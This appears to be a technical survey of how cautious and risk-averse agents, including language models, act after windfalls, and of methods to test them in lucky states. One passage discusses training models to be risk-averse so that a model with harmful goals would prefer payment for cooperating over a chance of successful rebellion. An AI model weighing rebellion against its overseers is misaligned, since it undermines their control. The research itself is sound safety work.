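When models chose their own bets, the share of the balance they staked rose by 28 percent after a win and by 58 percent after a loss. The dollar amounts can still be similar because a win leaves a larger balance to bet from. For example, a model that bets $10 out of $100 has $120 if it wins and $90 if it loses. Its next bet would be 12.8 percent of $120 after the win, or about $15, and 15.8 percent of $90 after the loss, or about $14.

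The 28 percent figure overstates the average change because the researchers counted every decrease as zero. A model that raised its share by 56 percent after half of its wins and cut it by 56 percent after the other half would also score 28. The measure also leaves out games in which the model stopped after a win, which is the best response on a machine where players lose money on average.

Raising the bet after a win is clearly careless if the model knows the odds, since every extra dollar staked loses 10 cents on average. But only a quarter of the prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning. With the other prompts, a win was weak evidence that the machine's odds might favor the player. Lee and colleagues compared prompts of equal complexity in four of the models and found that stating both numbers was associated with a bankruptcy rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Even with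 both numbers stated, 20 to 42 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the prompt's complexity.

A second experiment shows more clearly what models do after success. In each round, the model could stop or choose among three gambles, each of which lost 10 percent of the stake on average. Bankruptcies nearly doubled, from about 19 to 36 percent of games, when the prompt told the model to set itself a target, even though a target should give it a reason to stop. Models raised their target during play in 25 to 37 percent of these games, counting only targets they stated outright. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, doubled its money to $200 and then announced a new target of at least $500, to provide "a substantial buffer for future rounds."

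Some of those increases came after losses or partway to the target. But when the researchers counted only increases made after the balance had reached the old target, the four models they tested this way still made more of them with the target-setting prompts than without. So the models did not always stop when they reached a goal.

The greater danger came after losses. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it chose one stake for the whole game, and in 85 percent when it could change its stake every round. With a fixed stake, it usually quit after its first loss.

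### A larger test with a different result

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested a wider set of models and got a different answer. They collected 54,450 responses from 25 models. Each prompt described a gambler's earlier gain or loss, which was either still in play (a "paper" result) or already settled (a "realized" one). The model then chose the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5.

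The models wagered less after paper gains than a gambler who had broken even, but their stated preference was for more risk. Their stated attitudes therefore showed a house money effect while their bets showed the reverse, so a test of only one would have missed the discrepancy. The models also differed from people, who tend to take less risk after a settled loss, by wagering more after larger settled losses than after small ones.

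The two studies don't contradict each other directly because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues had the model play through a game, compared each bet with the one before it, and ignored decreases. Walsh and Barkett asked for a single bet in an imagined situation and compared it with the bet in the break-even case. They also pooled 25 models, which may not behave alike. There is no general answer yet to whether language models bet more after they win.

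Checking whether a model registers the gain is not enough either. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished settled from open results in 91 percent of new pairs of prompts, but strengthening the pattern did not change the median wager. Lee and colleagues, however, built a pattern from the difference between a model's bold and cautious bets. Removing it from their two open models lowered the share of the balance that the models staked by 4 to 5 percentage points.

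The six models in the slot-machine study are also several generations old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that conversational models make risky choices differently from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The behavior of older chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to that of current agents.

### Training language models to be risk-averse

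In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose deliberately making language models cautious by training them to value each additional unit of money or other resources less than the one before. If such a model turned out to have harmful goals, it would prefer a modest but likely payment for cooperating to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

The usual target is *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which values a gain of x dollars at

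u(x) = −e^(−αx).

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.01 per dollar. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is then worth about $38 to the agent, so it should take a sure $39 over the toss but turn down a sure $37.

A CARA agent's past gains don't affect its choices. A windfall of w multiplies every option's value by the same factor, e^(−αw), which leaves their order unchanged. The agent would avoid the hot stove after any windfall, because a burn always makes it worse off. It also never becomes bolder as it gets richer, unlike an agent that values its total wealth by its logarithm. With $100 in the bank, the logarithmic agent values the coin toss at $41 and prefers a sure $45, but with $10,000 it values the toss at almost $50 and prefers to gamble.

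Researchers have mostly tested whether caution learned at low stakes persists at higher ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 percent of the time at the highest stakes. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70 percent, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 percent, and directly altering the model's internal activity to 39 percent. Some of the caution carried over, but Zhang and colleagues consider even the best result too unreliable for a safety measure.

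Dhoot and colleagues tried to instill caution as a character trait. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and trained four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, to behave as if they had always read it. The training used open-ended situations without menus of numerical gambles. They then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task or making the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the standard menus. With the Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better.

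Higher stakes differ from greater wealth. The prompts state a bank balance, such as $25,000 or $70,000, but none of the test sets offers the same gamble at different balances, so they can't show whether a trained model stays as cautious after becoming rich, as CARA requires, or becomes less cautious.

It is also debatable whether a rich agent should stay that cautious. In one test question, the agent has $70,000. Option a has an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, option b has a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and each otherwise loses the whole $70,000. The average gains are about $14,000 for a and $679,000 for b, but the CARA agent picks a because it weighs large losses so heavily that its choice depends almost entirely on their probability. At these stakes it behaves much like a worst-case agent, and it would make the same choice if it had $70 million. Designers accept this partly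 because it simplifies training, since they can reward the right choice without knowing what else the agent owns.

Some models overshot even this target. The larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, stopped calculating on gambles close to the point of indifference and was too cautious on every one. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended side effect.

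Other training methods let developers adjust the degree of caution. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning made models match several chosen attitudes to risk, including CARA with different values of α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose users can choose its level of risk aversion when they run it. Their method uses CVaR to reduce rare but severely harmful text, so its good and bad outcomes are not monetary.

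### From imaginary money to agents at work

In most of these experiments, a win is only a description in the prompt. Training rewarded the models for other things, such as answers that people liked, and losing imaginary dollars doesn't reduce that reward. So a described windfall is not a return above a guarantee, and a larger bet afterward may only imitate gamblers in the training text. The models' parameters also don't change between games, so the experiments can't detect unlearning.

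An agent at work usually has to recognize good news for itself, in sales figures or test results, and then act on it over many steps. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) comes closer to this by having 16 current models buy produce for a simulated business. Over 859 runs, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. In the 485 runs examined in detail, every model bought 5 to 42 percent less than the rule did, and runs with smaller purchases earned less.

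In one run, broccoli sold out seven days in a row, which was partly good news because customers wanted more than the business had stocked. GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned "a modest increase" in its forecast. It then kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. The effect was the same as that of excess caution, although nobody had trained the model to be cautious and the cause may have been poor planning. Testers who only asked the model what it would do would have missed the problem.

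## How to bring an agent into lucky states

To find out what a cautious agent does after good luck, testers have to watch it act from a lucky state. If these states are rare, waiting for one takes too long, so testers have to create them. Most of the tools for this come from engineers who search for rare failures in aircraft systems, robots and game programs.

### Measuring luck

Testers first write down which environments the agent allows for and what return it can guarantee across them. An agent that plans by robust value iteration calculates this guarantee explicitly. For a trained network, testers can measure the average return against the strongest adversary they can build. This average is only an upper limit on the guaranteed return, because a stronger adversary might push the return lower.

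The best payoff that any strategy can guarantee may also differ from what the agent's own strategy guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) discusses poker programs whose strategies are only approximately optimal. It uses the worst-case payoff of the strategy the program plays, because the exact value of a large game may be infeasible to compute. The same choice makes sense for an imperfectly trained agent.

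The second step is to define luck at any point in a run:

luck = reward so far + guaranteed remainder − guarantee at the start.

The guaranteed remainder is the reward the agent can still secure from its current situation. After the windfall by the stove, luck is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. An agent can also be lucky before it collects any reward. If a drone can guarantee 2 at takeoff and then meets still air that lets it guarantee 7 for the rest of the flight, its luck is 0 + 7 − 2 = 5.

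If the agent always picks the action with the best worst case, as in robust value iteration, its luck never falls on average in any allowed environment. On average, it stays constant in the worst environment and can rise in milder ones. A careless action, such as touching the stove, lowers the agent's luck (from 10 to 9 in this case), so testers should record luck before the action they want to judge.

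Poker research already uses a similar running total. Jeary and Turrini adapt a 2015 method by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, in which k is the running total of "gifts" an opponent has given. After each round, the program adds to k its expected payoff against the most harmful opponent strategy that fits what it saw, and subtracts its worst-case payoff. It may switch to a riskier strategy only if that strategy can lose at most k more than the cautious one. In the game where the first player continues by mistake and the second player takes 5, k rises from 0 to 5. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) extends this approach by calculating the exact worst case of each candidate strategy before the agent uses it.

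Because k is calculated from expected payoffs, it counts an opponent's blunders but not good cards. The definition above counts both, so testers also need to choose the kind of luck as a third step. It can be a favorable draw at known odds, an environment milder than the agent assumed, or an event that none of the agent's hypotheses covers.

### Five ways to produce luck

The most natural method is to run the agent in ordinary conditions and select the lucky runs. Testers must select runs by the luck that came before the action, not by the final return. If they kept only the stove runs with a final return of 10, they would discard every run in which the agent burned its hand after the windfall, because those runs return 9. Selecting lucky runs also favors those in which the agent gambled and won, so the sample may make the agent look bolder than it usually is.

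A second method is to fix the random draws. Simulators take their chance events from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key, which acts as a seed and fixes all later draws. Testers can look for keys that produce a windfall and reuse them with every agent. Betten and colleagues also have each agent always take its most likely action, which would hide some careless acts. An agent that would otherwise act carelessly after 20 percent of windfalls would appear never to do so.

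With language models, testers can hold the model's own random draws fixed too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this to calculate what the model would have done with a different prompt. Testers could use the same technique to compare one run with and without a windfall.

Testers can also take an agent trained against an adversary and place it in a milder environment, as Beukman and colleagues did with their robots. But to test how the agent responds to a sudden improvement, they should start the run in harsh conditions and switch to mild ones partway through.

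Resetting the state is usually the fastest method because it skips the earlier steps. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method for teaching robots to recover from failures, restores the simulator to the state before a chosen action, substitutes another action and lets the current policy continue. Testers could restore the same state for two runs and add a windfall to only one of them.

The slowest method is to replay the whole history. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) replays a language-model agent to a chosen point, keeps the replay only if every step matches the original run, and then tries different continuations. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use replay for simulators whose internal state they can't read. They store the sequence of seeds and feed it in again from the start to return the simulator to the same hidden state.

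### How a reset can miss a failure

Suppose an agent touches the stove only when it remembers a windfall. If testers set its account to 10 but leave its memory blank, it may not touch the stove and so pass the test, even though it burns its hand after every real windfall.

Several of the agents described earlier could cause this problem. The flawed policy in the hot stove argument responds to a long alternating series of observations, which no single state contains. The infra-Bayesian agents store the value of branches that did not happen, and APE-V stores weights for its competing value functions. Resetting only the environment leaves all of these at their starting values.

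Testers can restore the agent's memory along with the environment if they know where the agent keeps it. A language-model agent's memory includes the conversation and any notes the agent has saved. If an agent is still training, its memory also includes the network's parameters and the stored runs it learns from. A test for unlearning must let the training continue after the windfall.

Replay rebuilds the agent's memory without requiring testers to find it. But if the recorded actions came from a different agent, the tested agent gets a history it would not have produced, such as a long series of reckless bets. Testers can avoid this by requiring the agent's own choice to match the recorded action at every step. They can also produce the same lucky state by reset and by replay, then compare how the agent behaves. If its behavior differs, its response depends on its history, and the reset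 alone is not a reliable test.

### Whether the agent could reach the state

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches with a probability above a small threshold α when it follows its own policy. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach with a probability above α, but the agent's own policy does not. *Unreachable* states are valid under the environment's rules, but no policy reaches them with a probability above α from the permitted starting positions.

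Testers need to set the threshold α below the probability of the lucky event they want to study. If α is one in a thousand, a state that follows a one-in-a-million windfall counts as unreachable even though it will sometimes occur.

Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by moving along line segments for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values from the screen and maximize average return. To create off-policy states, the researchers let an agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then take 10 or 20 random actions. They also started agents from positions that human players or other trained agents had reached. To create unreachable states, they built an editable version of the game.

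Two of the edits resemble good luck. One removed one to four enemies, and the other filled in one to four of the level's 88 segments, which brought the agent closer to completing it. When segments were filled in, the fully trained agent mostly stood still and often failed to complete any itself. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth.

Unfamiliarity is a more likely cause of this result than carelessness after good luck. The network's internal representation of these states was far from those of its training states, and moving the player to a random safe position, which isn't especially lucky, hurt performance similarly. The edit also removed some reward, because filled segments give no points, but the agent could still have scored much higher, since an agent trained with filled segments earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal score. To separate the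 effects of luck and unfamiliarity, testers who edit a state should also try an equally unfamiliar edit that brings no luck.

More varied training improved results across the edited games, where an agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the standard agent. *Explore-Go* (2024) likewise argues that training on more of the reachable states improves behavior in unreachable ones.

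Testers can confirm that an agent can reach a lucky state by replaying the random draws from the start and letting the agent choose every action. If the agent doesn't get there, its own choices may keep it out of that state, so a failure there may not matter in practice. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues express this kind of doubt about one of their aircraft scenarios, because it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. When no hypothesis covers the lucky outcome, the agent's model can't contain the state, so testers have to ask instead whether it could occur in the real world.

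The state must also give the agent a chance to do well. Betten and colleagues run several policies on each test case, keep the cases that at least one policy passes, and rank them by the share of policies that fail. With five policies, a case that four fail scores 0.8, and a case that all five fail scores 0.

### Searching for rare luck

Tests of ordinary failures often start with a search for dangerous situations. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Their program searches for a sequence of actions that completes a level, backs up whenever Mario dies, and marks the places where it backed up as dangerous. They then replayed the actions up to each of these places and handed control to the agent. The agent with the largest set of moves failed in about 38 percent of these tests, and the one with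 the smallest set failed in about 10 percent.

In a second search, the researchers looked for promising situations by repeatedly altering and recombining action sequences, favoring those that earned high rewards or visited new states. They then let the agent take over partway through these sequences and compared its reward with the original sequence's. This is close to a test of lucky states, but a high reward may come from well-chosen actions instead of luck. To find lucky states, the search should control the random draws and leave the actions to the agent.

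Adaptive stress testing works this way. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues train a second program to choose the disturbances, such as the maneuvers of other aircraft. This program receives

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- a penalty equal to the distance from failure if it doesn't, and
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability along the way.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program looks for the most likely run that ends in failure. The researchers tested a prototype collision-avoidance system on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none.

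The tester can define the event as anything, so the same method could look for good luck. The program would receive a bonus for runs in which luck reaches a target, and a penalty equal to the remaining gap for runs that fall short. Suppose the target is 10. A single windfall of 10 with probability 1/1,000 has a log-probability of −6.9, while two windfalls of 5, each with probability 1/20, have a total of −6.0. The program would learn to produce the two smaller windfalls, which are more likely.

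The search should stop controlling the draws once luck reaches the target. Otherwise the agent's later results might not reflect ordinary conditions. The method also needs probabilities, which Knightian uncertainty doesn't supply, so testers would have to pick one allowed environment and use its probabilities.

Another version runs two systems on the same seeds and looks for cases in which only one fails. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions for near-collisions that occurred with a new system but not with an older one, and found some from 10 of them. Testers could similarly compare a cautious agent with an ordinary one and look for lucky histories after which only the cautious agent wastes reward.

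Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that such searches tend to return unavoidable failures and to find the same kind repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge of the task to the search program's reward. A search for lucky states would probably need a similar change, or it might keep returning the most likely windfall.

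Recent methods reduce the number of simulator runs. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's training log to build a model of how the agent and its environment behave. The model predicts what would happen from thousands of proposed starting conditions, and the simulator then runs the 50 most promising. In a parking task, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in those 50 runs, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and 0.5 for random choice. In a driving task, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best competitor.

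Testers could train such a model to predict luck instead of failure, but it can only learn from what the log contains. If an adversary prevented nearly all windfalls during training, the model would have few examples to learn from. Logged results can also be out of date. When Xu and colleagues ran the finished agents again, the outcome changed for 2 percent of the parking layouts and 10 percent of the driving tracks.

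Testers can also use knowledge of the task to choose tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a method that starts with situations the task itself makes difficult, which reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random choice. Similarly, a tester who knows which situations produce windfalls can start with those.

### Keeping track of how likely the luck was

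A search can find examples of careless acts, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use. Two methods make lucky outcomes more common while keeping track of their real probability.

*Importance splitting* reaches rare events in stages. It relies on a function that gives states a higher number if the rare event is more likely to follow from them, as *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes. The measure of luck could serve as this function. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) summarizes one version, in which each stage starts from the runs that reached the next level in the previous stage.

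Suppose the levels are 3, 6 and 10, and a tenth of runs get from each level to the next. Three stages of 1,000 partial runs would produce about 100 states with a luck of 10, compared with about one from 1,000 ordinary runs. But many of the 100 states would share the same early history, so they would provide less information than 100 independent ones. The method doesn't help with a single jackpot, because there are no intermediate levels.

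*Importance sampling* changes how often an event occurs in testing, then corrects the estimate for that change. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a robot that fails in only 0.036 percent of ordinary runs, or about 1 in 2,800. If testers raise the probability of a windfall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, they weight each windfall run by 1/500 when estimating the overall failure rate.

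The correction becomes unreliable if some of the ways the event can happen remain too rare under the new odds. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this "under-coverage". For example, testers might make large windfalls common but leave long series of small gains rare. The few series that appeared would receive very large weights, and one or two could determine the whole estimate.

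### How many trials are enough

If an agent acts carelessly in 1 percent of lucky states, the chance of seeing no careless act in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so 299 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. For any failure rate p and confidence level c, the number is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often their search must repeat an action to see all its possible results.

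| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials in lucky states | Ordinary runs if luck occurs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The last column is an average, so to be 95 percent sure of getting at least 299 lucky runs, testers would need about 328,000 ordinary runs. If testers plan to accept one careless act, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out the same 1 percent rate.

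If an agent gets lucky once in 1,000 runs and acts carelessly in 1 percent of those lucky runs, it acts carelessly once per 100,000 runs. That may be negligible for an agent that runs a few times a day, but an agent that runs a million times a day would act carelessly about ten times a day.

Producing lucky states directly cuts the number of runs needed from 299,000 to 299, but only if the trials are independent and their luck resembles what the agent will meet in use. Running all 299 trials from one saved state tests only that state, and a deterministic agent with fixed random draws will do the same thing every time. Repeats may add little even when chance plays a part. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, repeating each continuation five times changed which of two actions looked better at only 4 percent of the tested points in one environment and 8 percent in another. Testers will therefore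 usually learn more by creating new lucky histories than by repeating old ones.

Some ordinary runs are still worth making. About 3,000 would produce around three naturally lucky states, far too few to measure a failure rate but enough to reveal an obvious difference from the states the testers created.

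## How to judge what the agent does there

When an agent in a lucky state does something odd, testers need to know whether it made a mistake. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, there is usually no definitive correct action for each state. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is any way of telling a right output from a wrong one. The simplest way around it is to give the agent a choice for which testers already know the right answer.

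### A choice with a known right answer

Touching the stove is such a choice if it lowers the return by 1 whatever happens afterward. To confirm this, testers fix all later random draws, calculate the return with and without touching the stove, and repeat this for every set of draws that could occur. Touching must give the lower return every time, because an action that is worse only on average may protect against a disaster.

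The verdict should depend on the agent's action, not on the final return. Betten and colleagues apply a pass-or-fail criterion to the record of a whole run. A criterion based only on the return would pass an agent that burns its hand after the windfall, because a return of 9 is still good.

The agent must also learn nothing useful from touching. One way to ensure this is to make this choice the last of the run, with nothing carried over to later runs. The agent has to know that the choice is the last, and its training must have included short runs, or it may keep exploring out of habit. Another way is to show the agent the reward each action would have given, whichever it picks.

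Finally, the environment must not depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, as Aryal and colleagues set it up, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds $1,000. Whatever the first box holds, taking both pays $1,000 more, so taking only the first looks careless. Yet if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents that take only the first box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. Testers can avoid this problem by drawing the random numbers without using any information about the agent.

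### Comparing easier and harder situations

In many realistic tasks, no action is worse than another in every outcome. Testers can still catch some mistakes by comparing two situations, one easier than the other. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which testers check whether two results relate as they should without knowing what either result should be.

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) applied this to trained agents. One state is easier than another if, whenever a policy can avoid failure from the harder state, some policy can also avoid it from the easier state under the same random draws. If an agent crashes in the easier state but not in the harder one, the crash was avoidable. For a highway task, they took a state in which the agent crashed and tried adding a car at a safe distance, up to 500 times. If the agent got through the heavier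 traffic even once, they counted the original crash as a mistake.

The method found about 71 of the 80 avoidable crashes on average. In a lunar landing task, at least half of all failures were unavoidable under any policy, so a plain count of crashes would have overstated the agent's mistakes. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) later built such comparisons automatically for classical planning problems and found mistakes much faster than earlier search-based methods.

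Good luck often makes a task easier in this sense, for example when a drone has extra fuel or a later deadline. Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes, because an agent that copes well in one state rarely fails in a much easier one. Testers should also try large changes with worst-case agents, because more luck lets such an agent lose more without lowering its guarantee.

Testers should compare the reward the agent collects *after* the windfall, because comparing crashes would miss the burned hand. If the windfall leaves all the same options open, the agent should be able to collect at least as much afterward as it would have without the windfall. An agent that collects −1 after the windfall and 0 without it fails this check. However, an agent that always touches the stove passes, because it collects −1 in both cases. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies,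 notes more generally that passing such checks is necessary for correct behavior but not sufficient.

### Measuring the three failures

The basic measure of carelessness is the share of lucky states in which the agent picks the worse action when testers offer it. Where no action is worse in every outcome, testers can set a tolerance. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a separate agent to estimate each action's value and counts an action as unacceptable if its value is at least a threshold δ below the best action's. Lowering δ catches smaller mistakes but also counts more errors in the value estimates as mistakes by the agent.

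To measure how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes, testers need the *gain forgone* in addition to the rate. This is the average reward of the best continuation from a lucky state minus the average reward the agent collects from the same state. An agent that touches the stove after 8 percent of windfalls forgoes an average of 0.08 per windfall. Testers should average over many random draws before comparing the two rewards. If they looked for the best action under each set of draws separately, they would penalize the agent for turning down a bad bet that happened to win.

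The gain forgone also measures excess caution, but here testers must compare the agent's choice with the best course of action given the evidence it has seen. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of reward to prevent a possible loss of 5, and its observations suggest that the loss now has only a 1 percent chance of happening. Protection would save 0.05 units on average, so choosing it forgoes 0.95. If the evidence instead suggested a 30 percent chance, protection would save 1.5 units on average, and the agent would be right to choose it even if the testers knew there was no danger.

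Plotting the gain forgone over time helps distinguish agents that stay cautious from those that are only slow to become bolder. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) tests an algorithm designed to win about as much as a worst-case strategy guarantees, and more against weak opponents. One opponent bet or called only when it held a king. The algorithm started exploiting this habit later than an ordinary learning method did, then gained at a comparable rate. From the total gain alone, this delay would look like a lower rate of gain.

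To test for unlearning, testers measure the agent's performance on a fixed set of tasks before, during and after further training. They also train a second copy for equally long without the windfalls. Suppose the success rate falls from 90 to 70 percent with the windfalls and from 90 to 85 percent without them. The windfalls then account for 15 of the 20 points lost. The lowest success rate and the final one both matter, because many agents recover. Testers need several pairs of copies, because each training run counts as one observation however many times they evaluate it.

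### Controls

An agent that touches the stove after good luck might touch it just as often without the luck, so testers first need to measure how often it does so in *neutral* runs, where its luck is zero. For this agent, a neutral run is one without a windfall. If the agent had instead allowed for a loss of 10, receiving nothing would be good luck.

Giving the agent the same choice after an unexpected loss shows whether any surprise has the same effect as a windfall. The loss should be about as large and as unfamiliar as the windfall.

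Comparing the cautious agent with a *risk-neutral* agent, which maximizes its average return, shows whether caution matters. The two agents should have the same network, training data and random seeds, and differ only in their objectives. Testers can check them on a problem where both objectives should lead to the same choices, as Aryal and colleagues did with their infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents. A mismatch there would point to a programming error.

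The last control is good luck that the agent's hypotheses *explain*. Suppose the agent has learned that a bell always announces a windfall of 10. Once the bell rings, the agent can guarantee 10 by leaving the stove alone but only 9 by touching it. The tie disappears, so an agent that was careless because of a tie should now leave the stove alone.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers give a worst-case agent 300 neutral runs and 300 runs with an unexplained windfall of 10. The agent's last choice in each run is whether to touch the stove and lose 1. The testers then run the three other controls.

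| Agent and condition | Runs in which it touches the stove | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, neutral | 3 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Worst-case, unexplained windfall | 24 of 300 | 8.0% |
| Worst-case, unexplained loss | 4 of 300 | 1.3% |
| Worst-case, explained windfall | 5 of 300 | 1.7% |
| Risk-neutral, unexplained windfall | 3 of 300 | 1.0% |

The agent touches the stove 7 percentage points more often after an unexplained windfall than in neutral runs. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, the usual 95 percent interval for the difference is

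p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Here this gives 7 ± 3.3, or about 3.7 to 10.3 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The formula is rough when events are rare. For the neutral runs alone, it gives a rate between −0.1 and 2.1 percent, although a rate can't be negative. The *Wilson interval* avoids negative rates and gives 0.3 to 2.9 percent. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for proportions in a study of human choices. Combining the Wilson intervals for both conditions changes the interval for the difference only slightly, to between 3.8 and 10.7 points.

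If testers use the same random seeds in both conditions, the runs form pairs, and the calculation should use the pairs in which the agent's choice differed. Suppose that in 22 pairs the agent touches the stove only after the windfall, in 1 pair only in the neutral run, and in 2 pairs in both runs. The difference is still 7 points, but its interval narrows to about 4.0 to 10.0.

Comparing the windfall condition with four others creates four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 percent error rate by four, which widens the first interval to about 2.8 to 11.2 points. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look convincing also causes false alarms. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* addresses both problems in a poker program that looks for weaknesses in an opponent. The program divides the 5 percent among 30 quantities and uses *confidence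 sequences*, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them.

### When touching the stove may be exploration

The invented test rules out useful exploration because the agent makes its last choice. In a longer run, the same action could be reasonable. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that, on lucky days, the stove pays 2 per touch instead of costing 1, and that one touch would settle the matter. With n choices left, trying it is worth

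0.1 × 2n − 0.9

on average, because the agent will keep touching the stove if it pays and stop if it doesn't. With one choice left the result is −0.7, and with six it is +0.3.

Touching the stove *only* after good luck doesn't prove carelessness either, because a cautious agent may have good reason to wait. The poker methods that Jeary and Turrini build on use what they gain from an opponent's mistakes to cover riskier play. In the same way, an agent with a luck of 10 can give up 1 on an experiment without endangering its original guarantee, while an agent with no luck can't.

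Psychologists use the *Horizon Task* to separate exploration from other errors. A player sees four results from two slot machines and then makes either one free choice or six. Information from the first free choice has no use in the short version but may improve later choices in the long one. Luo and colleagues analyzed data from 1,392 people and trained neural networks to predict the first free choice. On average, the networks predicted it correctly 81 percent of the time in the short version and 73 percent in the long one. The gap remained when the researchers also gave the networks each player's identity, and when they used only each person's first game.

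Luo and colleagues conclude that much of this extra variation is truly random, and that people choose more randomly when exploring is worth more. So a lack of pattern in when the agent touches the stove doesn't show that it is being careless. Testers should give the agent some lucky runs with one choice left and others with many. If it touches the stove only in the longer runs, exploration is the more likely explanation. Comparing separate runs is better than comparing early and late choices within one run, because people's sixth choice in the long version of the task was still less predictable than the only choice in the short version.

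*CogBench* (2024), which gives the Horizon Task to language models, also uses the four results shown at the start. When the model has seen one machine once and the other three times, choosing the less familiar machine counts as deliberate exploration. When it has seen both twice, choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. Testers could likewise show the agent equal numbers of lucky-day results for touching the stove and for leaving it alone. If it still touches the stove, unfamiliarity is probably not the reason.

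Exploration should also decline as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent suspects that touching the stove after a windfall brings a reward one time in five. If that were true, the probability of 21 burns in a row would be less than 1 percent. An agent that remembers those burns and keeps touching the stove just as often needs a reason other than exploration.

Kosoy's defense of exploration implies that a sufficiently open-minded agent may always be able to justify its burns as exploration, and no record of its behavior can completely rule out that explanation. Testers can instead decide in advance how many burns they will accept for the sake of learning, based on how much the agent could gain in the remaining time. Any burns beyond that limit count against the agent, whatever its motive.

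### From results to causes

The table gives the pattern that each likely cause should produce and a test that helps to separate it from the others.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is careless after unexplained luck but not after explained luck, and it values both actions equally | A tie | Raise the cost of the burn above the agent's luck. The careless acts should stop. |
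| Equally unfamiliar events without good luck cause similar mistakes | Too little training data | Train a copy on more such situations with the same objective. The mistakes should become rarer. |
| The agent values the worse action more highly, perhaps only since its latest training | A distorted estimate | Try both actions many times from the same state and compare the average returns with the agent's estimates. |
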